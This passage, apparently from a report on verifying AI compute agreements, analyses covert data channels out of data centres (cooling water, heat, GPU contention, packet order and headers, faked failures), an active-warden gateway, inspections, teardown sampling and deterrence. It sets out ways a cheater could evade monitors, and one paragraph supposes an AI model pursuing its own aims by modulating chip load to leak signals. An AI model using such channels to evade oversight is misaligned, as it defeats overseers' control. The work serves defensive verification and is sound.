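A second loop would avoid most of these problems. Many liquid-cooled data centres already use a sealed loop for the racks and pass its heat to a separate building loop through the thin metal plates of a heat exchanger. If the heat exchanger were inside the enclosure, the verifier could put the breaks in the building loop, where air and dirt do less harm. Sound would still pass through the plates, but it would stop at the breaks, where the water falls. Racks in the same pod could signal to one another through the sealed loop, which is acceptable if the verifier's boundary encloses the whole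 pod.

The verifier could also leave the pipes closed and put a noise source and a sensor in the water. Limiting a 1 MHz band to 1 kbit/s would take noise about 1,400 times as strong as the signal. This setup would be easier to add to an existing site than a tank, but both are untested.

### Heat

A workload can signal through heat without a planted transmitter, because every chip gets warmer when it works. In an experiment called BitWhisper, one computer varied its temperature and the one beside it detected the change with its built-in sensors. Choi and colleagues give the rate as 1 to 8 bits per hour. The bandwidth is only a tiny fraction of a hertz because a chip, its case and the air around it all take time to warm up and cool down.

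Cooling water could make thermal signalling faster, because it flows directly past the chips and carries warm and cool stretches out through the pipe. If the water temperature outside could follow changes at up to 1 hertz, with a signal 40 dB above the noise, the limit would be about 13 bits per second, which is thousands of times faster than BitWhisper but far below a kilobit per second. An open tank would mix the water and slow the signalling down again.

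### Which paths need no planted hardware?

The table ranks these paths by what unmodified machines have achieved. The third column gives the rates for purpose-built devices.

| Path | Unmodified computers | Purpose-built devices | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cables | 1,000 bit/s (desktop), 100 bit/s (server) | Several Mbit/s | Filter, with noise or a power buffer |
| Sound in air | 10–166 bit/s, with loudspeakers | 800 kbit/s over 0.7 m | Metal panels, bent ducts, noise |
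| Heat | 1–8 bits per hour | No known result | None needed at a kilobit limit |
| Sound in solids | No known rate | 17.37 Mbit/s through steel | Air gaps, soft mounts |
| Sound in water | No known rate | 120 Mbit/s in a laboratory | Falling water, or noise in the pipe |
| Electricity in water | No known rate | Unmeasured; estimate of 1.1 Mbit/s | Grounded metal pipe |

Power cables are the highest priority by a wide margin, and the margin may grow once someone tests a rack of accelerators. The verifier could leave the last three paths until it has reason to suspect planted devices, although soft mounts and grounded pipes are cheap enough to install at the start. The power filters will probably take the longest to obtain because they are still largely handmade.

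## How can timing carry a message, and how is it removed?

A program can send a message by varying when it does things it is allowed to do. Sheet metal and filters don't stop this, because the message travels through equipment that has to keep working. Inside a node, one program can slow another down in a pattern that the second can measure. On the monitored cable, a server can vary the timing and order of the packets it sends (small blocks of data, each with an address header).

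### Programs that share a chip

When two programs share hardware, each can detect the other because its own work takes longer. Companies that rent out GPUs therefore try to keep their customers' programs separate. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into partitions, each with its own cores.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two leaks between such partitions on Nvidia's GH200, a module that joins a processor and a GPU. The module counts how often the GPU reads each region of the processor's memory, and moves the busiest regions to the GPU's own memory. All partitions share one pool of 256 counters, so one program's activity can prevent a move that another program expects. The second program detects this by timing its own reads. Two cooperating programs sent 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. A faster version reached 15,500 bits per second with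 about 5% errors, which would leave roughly 11,000 after ideal error correction. The other leak, in the driver software that operates the GPU for every partition, carried 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors.

Nvidia told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share its NVLink connections. The researchers reply that their attack does not need a shared connection. They suggest giving each partition its own counters and isolating the driver, but they tested neither fix. Nvidia sells software that gives each customer a separate driver, but not yet for this type of processor. Even then, the delays might reappear in the layer that manages the drivers.

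Programs that share cores can communicate much faster. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) used an Nvidia feature that lets several programs run on the same cores at once. With a sender and a receiver on each of an H100's 132 cores, they reached 44 Mbit/s with fewer than 1% errors, almost 3,000 times the best rate between partitions. The older A100 and V100 chips reached 27 and 20 Mbit/s. MIG should prevent this, because the channel depends on shared cores. Han and Talbot make the same point about a related attack that slows another program several hundredfold.

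Even programs on separate GPUs may share the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) sent 512 bits from one GPU to another at 20 bits per second without an error. The error rate was 0.5% at 50 bits per second and about 9% at 100. The channel works only if both GPUs use the same memory controller, the circuit that manages access to part of the memory. A busy GPU on the same controller lengthened the receiver's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while one on another controller lengthened them by 0.3 nanoseconds. Assigning the two programs to different controllers therefore practically removes the channel.

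Song and colleagues tested a second defence, in which a program always uses the same amount of memory. When that amount was 256 megabytes, an observer could do no better than guess what the program was doing. This protects an innocent program from spying, but a deliberate sender would leave the defence off. Their tests also found no measurable leak from a widely used system for serving language models, but this is only mildly reassuring because that system was not deliberately sending anything.

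### When does signalling inside a node matter?

These results make little difference if the prover runs its own software on its own pod, because chips inside the verifier's boundary may exchange data freely. A hidden program can write its output to memory, and a declared program can read it there at full speed.

Contention for hardware matters when a boundary separates two programs on the same machine. Suppose a cloud company honestly declares what its customers run, but one customer hides a second workload in a partition with no network access. The hidden workload could signal to the customer's declared program in a neighboring partition that has access. Sending a page of text would take about two seconds at the fastest rate in *PAGE404*, or 20 minutes at 20 bits per second, the rate between separate GPUs. The company could prevent both kinds of signaling by renting out only whole servers,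 but some capacity would sit idle when customers need less.

Even 20 bits per second would be too much in the sealed computers that perform replay, which is a good reason to keep each side's programs on separate machines.

A message passed between programs still has to leave the pod. If the second program sends it over the monitored cable, replay can check the words, so the message is more likely to escape detection if the program hides it in their timing.

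### Gaps, counts and order

*Making a covert channel on the Internet* (Steele, 2014) describes the basic method, which researchers at Cornell University had developed further. Packets normally have a standard gap between them, and a sender can make some gaps longer and others shorter to encode a message. A long journey over the internet distorts the gaps slightly, but a long gap stays longer than a short one, so the receiver can still read the message.

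In *PHY Covert Channels*, the Cornell researchers Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon (2014) varied the gaps by less than a millionth of a second in the physical layer, the lowest level of a network, where each bit becomes a pulse on the cable. In *Chupja--PHY Covert Channels*, Weatherspoon (2015) says that most timing channels work at higher levels and are slow and easy to detect, and describes the new channel as many orders of magnitude faster. Steele adds that ordinary methods cannot detect the new channel.

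A verifier who cannot reliably spot unusual gaps between packets can still remove all the gaps. A device at the boundary could collect packets for 10 milliseconds, then send them back to back. This would remove the gaps, but the sender would still decide how many packets each window contains. Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much information the sender could convey this way on a link of 100 gigabits per second. They assume packets of 200 bytes, about the size a chatbot service needs to send a reply one token at a time.

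100 × 10⁹ bits per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 1,600 bits = 625,000 packets per window

log₂(625,000) ≈ 19 bits per window

With 100 windows a second, the count can carry 1.9 kbit/s, which is within a single-digit kilobit limit but uses a good part of it.

The order of the packets can carry far more. A set of n distinguishable packets has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so the most that their order can carry is:

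log₂(625,000!) ≈ 625,000 × (log₂ 625,000 − 1.44) ≈ 11.1 million bits per window

That is about 1.1 Gbit/s, enough to send the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples in under nine minutes. Cankaya and colleagues call order the dominant timing channel but give no rate for it, so this figure is calculated from their other numbers.

A real sender would manage less, because the packets of a single connection normally have to arrive in sequence, so the sender can only vary how different connections take turns. Two connections that share the link equally could still carry about 62 Mbit/s, since each packet can come from either one. A slower link wouldn't remove the channel, since even on a pod that needs only 10 Gbit/s, the theoretical limit for packet order is about 91 Mbit/s.

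Cankaya and colleagues point out that most research on timing channels considers only one stream of packets, whereas a prover controls every stream that leaves the data centre. Hashes from an ordinary tap can record the order in which packets passed, but they don't help much because the verifier has no reference order to compare it with. The order normally depends on small differences in how quickly each server finishes its work.

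A sender can also encode a message in packet headers. For each connection, one side picks a port number, which identifies the program the packets belong to. A server that opens a connection to fetch data typically picks from about 28,000 port numbers, so each choice can carry almost 15 bits. In the other direction, a customer could send 1 kbit/s into the pod by choosing between two port numbers for each of 1,000 requests a second.

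### Closed connections and faked failures

A server could also encode a message in the times at which it opens or closes connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this channel to be much slower than packet order, but they do not estimate its rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a server closes 1,000 connections a second and can delay each closure by up to a second. If that second is divided into 100 windows, the choice of window carries 6.6 bits per closure, or 6.6 kbit/s in total. The verifier could reduce this rate by keeping connections open between requests, or by allowing them to close only at widely spaced times.

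A prover can also pretend that its hardware has failed. From outside, a failure looks like a reply that breaks off, and the point where it breaks off can carry information. To estimate the rate, Cankaya and colleagues use data from Meta's training of its Llama 3 models, in which a GPU ran for about 50,000 hours per unexpected interruption. A site with 200,000 GPUs would then have about 96 failures a day. If replies are up to 8,000 tokens long, the choice of where to stop is worth 13 bits:

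96 × 13 ≈ 1,250 bits per day

The prover can also send information by choosing which replies to interrupt. At 2,000 tokens per second per GPU, such a site could send more than 4 billion replies of this length a day. Choosing 96 of them conveys about 2,600 more bits, but the total is still less than 4 kbit a day.

This low rate depends on how many failures the verifier accepts. Replies also break off because of software faults, overloaded servers and customers who disconnect, which may be far more common than broken chips. If the verifier tolerated one incomplete reply in 1,000, the same site could, by a similar calculation, send about 1.2 kbit/s through faked failures. An agreement would therefore need a limit on the failure rate, based on measurements of a real service.

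Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening the recorded traffic for suspicious failure rates. If that is not enough, the device at the boundary could add fake failures that an outside observer could not tell from real ones. Some customers would then receive broken replies.

### Hidden signals in the light

A simple fibre link sends bits by changing the brightness of its light, and a tap built for that link reads only the brightness. Cankaya and colleagues warn that a prover could hide another signal in the light's phase (the timing of its wave) or its polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates). Commercial long-distance links already use both to carry data, so a hidden channel could in principle be about as fast as the brightness signal.

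A tap that only splits off part of the light cannot stop such a signal, because the rest reaches its destination unchanged. The verifier has to end the beam at the boundary and send new light onwards, which also stops a fibre from serving as a microphone.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues propose installing, at the edge of a site, a Secure Gateway Device that would deal with all these channels on the cable. It is an active warden, a device that intercepts traffic, removes the sender's choices about its form, and forwards it.

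The gateway would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts customers' requests from the internet. A large site would probably use many gateways, perhaps one per pod. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway can hash the encrypted data, and the prover keeps the keys for later checks. The choice of key could then carry a message, so the prover and verifier might have to generate the keys together.

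When a reply leaves the pod, it first reaches a receiver, which converts the light into electrical bits. This removes any signal carried in the light's phase or polarisation.

The gateway then rewrites the header. It sets unused bits to zero and replaces port numbers, session identifiers and starting sequence numbers with random values. The values are random because an outsider who could predict them might be able to take over a connection, although fixed values would be easier to check. The gateway keeps a table of the old and new values so that later packets still reach the right program. The table needs about 200 bytes per connection, or 40 megabytes for 200,000 connections.

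The gateway stores packets and releases them on a fixed schedule at the link's full speed, so the sender can't signal through the gaps between them. It gives each connection a fixed number of packets per window, so the sender can't signal through how many it sends. It also puts the connections in a standard order, so their order can't carry a message. The sender can then vary only the times at which connections open, close or fail.

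Lastly, a processor hashes each group of packets, as an ordinary tap would. The hash covers only the contents, so the gateway can compute it before or after rewriting the headers. The gateway does not change the contents, so it does not remove a message hidden in the wording of a reply.

### Two parties, one gateway

Neither side can trust a gateway built by the other, because the verifier's might leak the prover's secrets and the prover's might let hidden messages through. Inspecting the chips would not solve this problem. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance that a capable adversary has not tampered with a chip. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each side controls some of the parts and monitors the others.

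A passive fibre splitter is a piece of glass that divides a beam of light into two copies without any electronics. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction, so the observer cannot send anything back. A splitter on the link to the verifier gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left.

The verifier controls the processor that computes the hashes, and could make it send secrets in the timing of the hashes or in the light that carries them. The prover therefore runs its own re-timing device on the optical link from that processor. The verifier has another splitter after this device, to check that the device has not changed the hashes.

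The random values for the headers are harder, because whoever picked them could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a number and sends the other a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Once both commitments have arrived, the two sides reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. Neither side can steer the result, and it is random as long as at least one side picked at random. The two sides prepare these values in bulk so that packets don't wait. The gateway uses the values strictly in order, which both sides can check by watching its output.

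One weakness may remain, because both sides know the coming values in advance. A prover could try to open a particular connection just when a useful value reaches the front of the queue. Keeping each value sealed until the gateway needs it would prevent this but add delay.

The prover also worries that the verifier could guess the text behind a hash. If each hash covered only one token, the verifier could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and use them to read every reply. Longer sequences quickly become harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single chip as fast as those that mine Bitcoin could try all plausible sequences of up to six tokens in a month, assuming about 1,000 plausible tokens at each step. They recommend at least ten tokens per packet. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would also solve the problem.

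### Delay and padding

A window of 10 milliseconds delays a packet by at most that long, and Cankaya and colleagues consider delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds. A chatbot's users would hardly notice the shorter delay, since the paper assumes that a model takes about 30 milliseconds to produce each token. Delays in this range would be a serious problem on backend links, where chips may wait for one another's data many times a second. Longer windows leave the sender fewer choices per second. If the gateway did not hold the number of packets per window constant, that number could carry about 1,900 bits per second with 10-millisecond windows, but only about 226 with 100-millisecond windows.

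Fixing the number of packets per window uses more bandwidth. A model that produces a token every 30 milliseconds has data to send in only one of every three 10-millisecond windows. If each connection must send one packet per window, the other two windows need dummy packets, and the connection uses three times as much bandwidth as before.

Padding also hides a gap only from someone who cannot tell a dummy packet from a real one. That is usually enough against eavesdroppers. *NetShaper* (2024) addresses that problem by reshaping traffic to limit what packet sizes and timing reveal, and it lets the operator trade privacy against bandwidth and delay. But a verifier must also guard against the recipient, who may be working for the prover and can see which packets contain text. In the example with one token every 30 milliseconds, the pattern of real and dummy packets could carry up to about 90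 bits per second on each connection. A hundred such connections could carry about 9 kbit/s, which is more than a verifier with a 5 kbit/s limit would allow in total.

To close this gap, the gateway would have to release the text itself at a steady pace. It could delay the start of each reply and then send one token in every fourth window, which is slightly slower than the model writes. If the model still fell behind, the gateway would have to count the delay as a failure. Sending each reply only when it is complete would be simpler, but users would no longer see the text appear as the model writes it.

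### Earlier wardens

The term "warden" comes from a puzzle that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in the 1980s, in which two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a prison warden reads. An active warden also changes the letters. According to Cankaya and colleagues, Fisk and others built an early software active warden for internet traffic in 2003.

Later work has tried to make wardens faster. Xing, Kang and Chen (2020) designed *NetWarden* to avoid the performance loss that earlier defences caused. It runs on programmable network switches at the full speed of the link, and makes up for the delays it causes by temporarily speeding up the affected connections. Xing and colleagues report that it reduces both timing channels and messages in packet headers, with little disturbance to normal traffic.

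Many defences first look for suspicious traffic and then disturb only that traffic. *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts* (Li and Song, 2026) found that existing detectors are unreliable when the type of traffic changes, and that some often flag innocent traffic. The Secure Gateway Device treats all packets alike, so it does not depend on detection. For its re-timing step, Cankaya and colleagues draw on *Delay Normalization Technique to Disrupt Covert Timing Channels Using Active Warden* (Uttarwar and Dakhane, 2025), which uses a warden to even out the delays between packets.

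A general-purpose warden is still hard to build, especially for large networks, because each countermeasure is closely tied to one way of hiding data (Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione, 2025, *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels*). The gateway's designers have an advantage because they can restrict its traffic to a few standard formats, while an ordinary internet provider has to carry whatever its customers send.

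Earlier wardens also assume that one party owns the network and trusts the device. Cankaya and colleagues say the splitters and the coin-flip protocol remove that assumption. These are probably the least tested parts of the design, since the earlier prototypes did not need them.

### From simulation to hardware

Cankaya and colleagues tested their design only in a Python simulation, which handled about 39 Mbit/s. A 100 Gbit/s link is over 2,500 times faster. They argue that existing hardware can reach that speed, because NetWarden-style switches already clean traffic at 100 Gbit/s and stock exchanges use fast network taps to timestamp every trade.

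Hashing should not be a bottleneck either. A site with 100,000 GPUs that sends 200 million tokens a second, each in its own 200-byte packet, produces 320 gigabits per second. By their estimate, one reprogrammable chip that costs about $4,000 could hash more than 400 gigabits per second using 13% of its circuits.

The prover must also store the traffic for later checks. In the same worst case, a year of replies would fill 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives to hold them would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Packing several tokens into each packet and compressing the data could cut the volume by orders of magnitude.

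None of these estimates shows that the parts work together. Cankaya and colleagues have no hardware demonstration in their paper, and they call for specialists in network and physical security to attack the design. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts that cost less than the team's time. The device could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking the results. A useful first test would be to let a hostile sender control the AI server and measure how many bits per second still reach a receiver on the other side of the gateway.

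## What inspections, guards and equipment would a site need?

Enclosures, power filters and the gateway on the data link protect a pod only if nobody opens, replaces or bypasses them. A site therefore also needs guards and inspectors, and how much they must watch depends on where the verifier draws the boundary.

### Node, rack, pod or site

Chips inside the same boundary can cooperate unobserved, so drawing boundaries around smaller units limits the computing power a cheater can combine. The pod of 576 GPUs from the earlier examples could repeat the training of Covenant-72B in about 11 days, while a single rack of 72 GPUs would need almost three months. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take the pod a little over seven months and the rack nearly five years.

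Smaller units cost more because each needs its own enclosure, sensors and noise sources. MIRI expects power filters to be the main expense, but their number might hardly change, since each of the pod's 64 power cables needs one whatever the unit size. The data links are a bigger obstacle, because a boundary around each rack would force the verifier to monitor the heavy traffic between racks. A boundary around each node would also cut the fast links that let the GPUs in a rack work almost as one machine.

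Using smaller units also increases the total leakage allowed if each unit has the same allowance. On the example site of 100,000 GPUs, an allowance of 1 kbit/s per pod adds up to 174 kbit/s, while the same allowance for each of the 1,389 racks adds up to 1.4 Mbit/s. If the units were racks, the verifier would therefore need a stricter limit per rack or a better barrier around the building.

MIRI thinks the verifier needs no unit larger than a pod when pods only answer customers' requests. A handful of transceivers per pod is then enough to stop the prover's light at the pod's boundary and retransmit the data with new light. A pod that takes part in a large training run would need hundreds of transceivers, which would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of its servers.

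MIRI suggests a cheaper option for such pods: one sensor monitors many fibres in turn, and an optical switch picks the next fibre at random. The sensor could detect light at unexpected wavelengths but could not remove it. Alternatively, the verifier could draw the boundary around the whole training cluster. That avoids monitoring the traffic between pods, but a hidden training run could then use every chip in the cluster.

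### Guards, cameras and seals

Cankaya says the verifier would have to constantly watch the outer perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, the devices they touch, the cabling of the taps and sensors, and any unusual radio signals or sounds from the servers. Inspectors would randomly check simpler things, such as fibre splitters, seals, and whether each sensor works as specified. Even after an inspection, neither side would trust a chip that it had not made and assembled in its own country.

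Seals cannot replace guards. Cankaya doubts that any seal will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. MIRI suggests embedding the electronics of filters and noise sources in clear resin full of reflective particles. Auditors would record the random pattern of particles, which would be very hard to restore after someone cut into the resin. But checking the pattern reveals only tampering that happens after it is recorded, so a device that left the factory with a hidden flaw would pass.

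The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses tamper-evident cameras that its staff check in person. Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centres. The cameras should film only the outside of the enclosures, because a hidden workload could use the servers' indicator lights to send a message through any camera that sees them.

IAEA inspectors also visit sites during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. In a data centre, such visits could reveal a space under the floor where a receiver could be hidden. Existing buildings can't be inspected this way, and MIRI expects a building's structure to be harder to check than standard server parts. MIRI proposes placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack to reveal drilling from below, because the glass would shatter if a drill touched it.

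Inspectors could steal the prover's secrets or plant devices of their own. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where representatives of the inspected state accompany inspectors throughout their visits. Cankaya adds that the prover may insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

### From a quick look to a teardown

Superficial checks of the enclosures and the verifier's own equipment take little time, and MIRI thinks they could cover most pods on a site. Opening a server requires switching it off, but can reveal ordinary parts that the prover did not declare, such as an extra hard drive that would keep data through a scheduled memory wipe.

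Inspectors can find changes inside a component by comparing its X-ray with that of a known good one. Electronics buyers already use this method to find counterfeits. It requires a trustworthy reference, since a manufacturer that altered every unit would have altered the reference too.

In a destructive teardown, inspectors take hardware away and cut it up, with practically unlimited time to search. MIRI's survey says it is unclear whether this favours the defender, and offers only an intuition that a capable agency would find most of what a prover could hide. Chips are the hardest case. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory removes a chip's layers (up to 100) and scans each with an electron microscope. The laboratory can save time by grinding several copies down to different layers at once, but this destroys more chips.

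Some sabotage is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. This is less worrying for side channels than for secure processors, because a fast hidden link usually needs an antenna, a transducer or a fibre, which are all much larger than such changes. An altered chip could send a slower signal by varying its power consumption, but ordinary software can do that too.

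### How many racks would inspectors have to destroy?

If a share p of all racks contains a hidden device, and inspectors tear down n racks at random, the chance that they find at least one device is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a device when they take its rack apart. For ten racks, P reaches 95% only if p is about 26%. A prover that had altered 1% of its racks would escape a ten-rack teardown about nine times in ten. To find such a prover with 95% confidence, the inspectors need:

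n = log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 299 racks

| Share of racks altered | Teardowns for a 95% chance of a find | Value of racks destroyed, at $4 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | $40 million |
| 10% | 29 | $116 million |
| 1% | 299 | $1.2 billion |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $12 billion |

The formula assumes an unlimited number of racks. On a single site with 1,389 racks, inspectors never draw the same rack twice, which lowers the figure for 1% to about 267 racks, still 19% of the site.

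Inspecting single servers instead of whole racks would not help much, because each teardown would cost less but a smaller share of the units would contain a device. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of m devices, inspectors have to search about 1 − 0.05^(1/m) of the hardware, however they divide it. That is roughly a fifth for 14 devices, 63% for three and 95% for one.

The number of teardowns also depends on whether the boundary surrounds a pod or a single rack. Chips in a pod can share data freely, so one hidden transmitter can serve all eight racks. A prover that wants to use a tenth of its pods for hidden work therefore has to alter only 1.25% of its racks, and the formula gives 239 teardowns. If each rack had its own boundary, the prover would need a transmitter in every rack it used. It would then have to alter 10% of its racks, and 29 teardowns would be enough.

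Sampling can therefore deter a prover from planting devices throughout a site, but it will probably miss a few, and a single hidden fibre could carry a 70-billion-parameter model out of the site in seconds. To guard against the devices that sampling misses, the verifier has to rely on the enclosure and on tracing every object that crosses it.

The verifier can reduce the waste by destroying only the parts most likely to hide something, such as power supplies and cable assemblies, as MIRI suggests. If those parts made up 2% of a rack's price, sampling 299 racks would cost $24 million instead of $1.2 billion. Cheaper, less thorough checks can also help if the verifier does enough of them. If X-rays found three in ten hidden devices, the verifier would have to X-ray about 1,000 racks to match 299 perfect teardowns, but the racks would stay intact.

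Repeated inspections also raise the chance of detection, because a planted device has to stay hidden for as long as the prover uses it. If inspectors tear down ten racks every quarter, a prover with 1% of its racks altered has a 33% chance of being caught within a year and an 87% chance within five.

### What would it cost?

MIRI estimates that the parts for a pod of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, which is 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the hardware at $4 million per rack. For the example site's 174 pods, the parts would cost $6 million to $26 million.

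MIRI labels the estimate "work in progress", and the prices in it assume mass production for AI clusters worldwide. Much of the gap between the low and high figures comes from the handmade power filters. For the low figure, MIRI doubled the total price of a filter's main components to cover assembly and testing. The estimate also suits inference better than training. If a training pod needed 500 transceivers at $500 each, the transceivers alone would cost $250,000.

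The estimate covers only parts, not guards, inspectors, downtime and destroyed racks, which could easily cost more than the equipment. Tearing down ten racks once would destroy $40 million of hardware, more than the upper estimate for equipping the whole site. Doing so every quarter would cost $160 million a year, or almost 3% of the price of the site's hardware.

The other costs look smaller. If a site needed 20 guard posts staffed around the clock, with five people per post at $150,000 a year each, the guards would cost $15 million a year, about 0.3% of the hardware's price. A small data centre might need almost as many guards, which would take a much larger share of its budget. A rack that loses its $4 million value over five years costs about $2,200 for each day it stands idle. Opening a rack for two days therefore costs about 1/900 as much as destroying it, not counting labour or accidental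 damage.

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. On these assumptions, equipment and guards could stay below 1% in the first year, but regularly destroying whole racks would exceed it.

### Why a cheater might be at a disadvantage

MIRI's case for cheap defences assumes a covert adversary, meaning one that may cheat but fears being caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) developed this idea for parties who distrust one another but want to compute something together from their private data. Protocols that withstand a party willing to do anything are slow. Against a covert adversary, a reasonable probability of catching cheating is enough, and protocols that only have to achieve this can be much faster.

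An attacker in ordinary computer security can fail repeatedly and needs only one success, but MIRI argues that under an agreement, the prover loses if the verifier catches it once. The verifier can therefore keep adding imperfect layers of defense. Three independent layers that each catch half of all attempts would together catch seven in eight.

If 1% of racks are altered and inspectors tear down ten racks a quarter, the probability of exposure in the first year is 33%. To deter cheating, the loss from exposure would then have to be about three times the expected gain. Modest sampling can therefore deter a prover that has a lot to lose, but not one that expects a decisive military advantage from cheating and only a diplomatic protest if caught.

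MIRI expects the defender to have the advantage in guarded facilities, but this judgement comes from a three-week study, and the supporting argument has several weak points.

### Attacks rehearsed on a replica

A prover that practises in secret on a copy of the verifier's equipment can discard every attack that any layer catches, which undermines the calculation that treats the layers as independent. Cankaya replies that a successful attack must still get past all the layers at once, every time, and exploit a flaw that public testing did not find.

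He adds that disabling the verifier's monitors would not be enough, because the prover would also have to make them produce convincing records. This is a good argument against attacks on the taps, but it does not apply to a faint transmitter, which succeeds if the sensors work normally and report nothing.

The sampling formula also limits what a prover can learn from rehearsal. After 100 practice runs without an alarm, it can be 95% confident only that the risk per run is below 3%. A prover that sends data every day for a year and wants a total risk below 5% needs a daily risk of about 0.014%. It would need more than 21,000 clean runs to establish that with the same confidence, each as demanding as a day at the real site.

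A state also cannot use a replica to learn when the next inspection will be or whether its staff will stay loyal. Baker and colleagues point out that evading technical checks requires people to find weaknesses and tamper with hardware, and any of them might reveal the scheme. Building and running a replica would involve more such people. A state could limit this risk with a small, carefully vetted team.

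### When an alarm could be a fault

Cankaya notes that a failed check could mean cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a mistake in the verifier's software. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but excusing every fault would let the prover cheat and blame the equipment. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

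In an online discussion of his draft, one reader doubted that catching a single instance would be enough if the verifier uses AI programs to judge whether a model's outputs break the rules. The reader argued that such programs would raise many false alarms, and a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to ignore them. Another reader added that a cheater would not need to avoid detection, because it could keep its activity within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifier learned to dismiss the alarms. That reader saw capturing evidence as an engineering problem but could not think of anything to build that would fix attribution.

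The same objection applies to radio and power sensors. Suppose a hidden signal has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm, the verifier investigates one alarm in ten, and half of those investigations reach a firm conclusion. The chance of exposure is then only 2.5%.

A related complaint in the same discussion was that replay would fail too often because AI software does not always give identical results. The draft's author replied that common inference software does give identical results under fixed conditions, and the critic accepted this for inference but not for training. If the author is right, replay should produce fewer false alarms, but this would not help with the physical sensors.

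Cankaya proposes testing the system in advance to learn what its usual false alarms look like. The two sides would also agree on an escalating investigation that ends by identifying either an error or malice, though he leaves the details open. For the computers that perform replay, he suggests an agreed limit on the number of faults. A similar limit on sensor alarms would restrict how much a cheater could hide among them, though it would not show which alarms had innocent causes.

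Baker and colleagues describe one possible escalation. It starts with a request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. The verifier can then investigate the suspicious facility more intensively, for example by sampling more of its chips. Later steps could include access to normally confidential information and, in an emergency, switching off some or all of the clusters. Partial penalties for unresolved cases would discourage a prover from building a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

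An investigation could also find cheating but fail to convince anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (Kolesnikov and Malozemoff, 2015) describes this as a drawback of the original covert model, in which the honest party may detect cheating but cannot prove it to a third party. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, had proposed protocols that produce a proof of cheating anyone can check. They believe the fear of public humiliation or legal consequences deters far more strongly, so even a small chance of detection would be enough.

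The taps come close to this standard. Both sides hold the same hashes, so a prover that cannot produce the matching data has no easy excuse. Physical evidence is easier to dispute. Someone clearly put a transmitter inside a server if one is found there, but the prover can claim that the inspectors planted it, or blame a supplier or a disloyal employee. Both sides would have to film each teardown and keep joint custody of the parts. Signals made by software, including the radio and power-line channels that a verifier should address first, leave no such evidence.

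### When the prover stops fearing detection

Deterrence fails if a government decides that the agreement is no longer worth keeping. It can then expel the guards and disconnect the taps, so it no longer needs side channels. The equipment cannot prevent this but would make it obvious, and Baker and colleagues note that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. The main concern is then how far the prover got in secret beforehand. More frequent checks shorten the time it can work undetected, at a roughly proportional increase in cost.

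A prover close to an important result might accept a high risk of exposure for a few days rather than leave openly. This would weaken the physical limits as well, because they assume that a sender stays too quiet to set off the sensors. A sender that ignores alarms could transmit with a thousand times the power and raise the maximum data rate up to a thousandfold. An alarm would then have to lead to a shutdown within hours, before anyone had established who was to blame.

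One reader of Cankaya's draft raised another case, in which the prover is honest but its AI model is not. The draft's threat model covers only two groups of people, so it leaves this case out. The threat of consequences after discovery might not deter a model that pursued its own aims. Enclosures and filters would still weaken the model's signals, and it could not plant hardware without help. But it could vary the load on the chips it runs on, and neither government would know there was anything to declare.

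## How would a hidden workload be caught if a little information still gets out?

Even a 1 kbit/s leak can carry about five million tokens a day, so a prover could still collect a hidden model's answers after the verifier has installed every barrier. The verifier must also check what the chips have been doing. It can add up the declared work to see how much chip time is left over, make the prover erase undeclared models, and measure the chips' power draw for signs of the wrong kind of work.

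### Adding up the declared work

Compute accounting compares the work that the prover declares with the most that its chips could have done. According to Scher and Thiergart, the operator tries to show that too few unverified chip operations, or chip hours, remain to carry out a violation. The prover reports what each chip ran and when. The verifier replays random samples of this work, then subtracts the time taken by the confirmed work from the total time the chips were available.

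For large training runs, a rough account of chip time is enough. Suppose the verifier can account for 90% of the chip time on the example pod of 576 GPUs. A prover using the other 10% would need about six years for a run of 10²⁵ operations, instead of seven months with the whole pod. The limit on leakage also stops the prover from pooling the spare time of many pods for one run.

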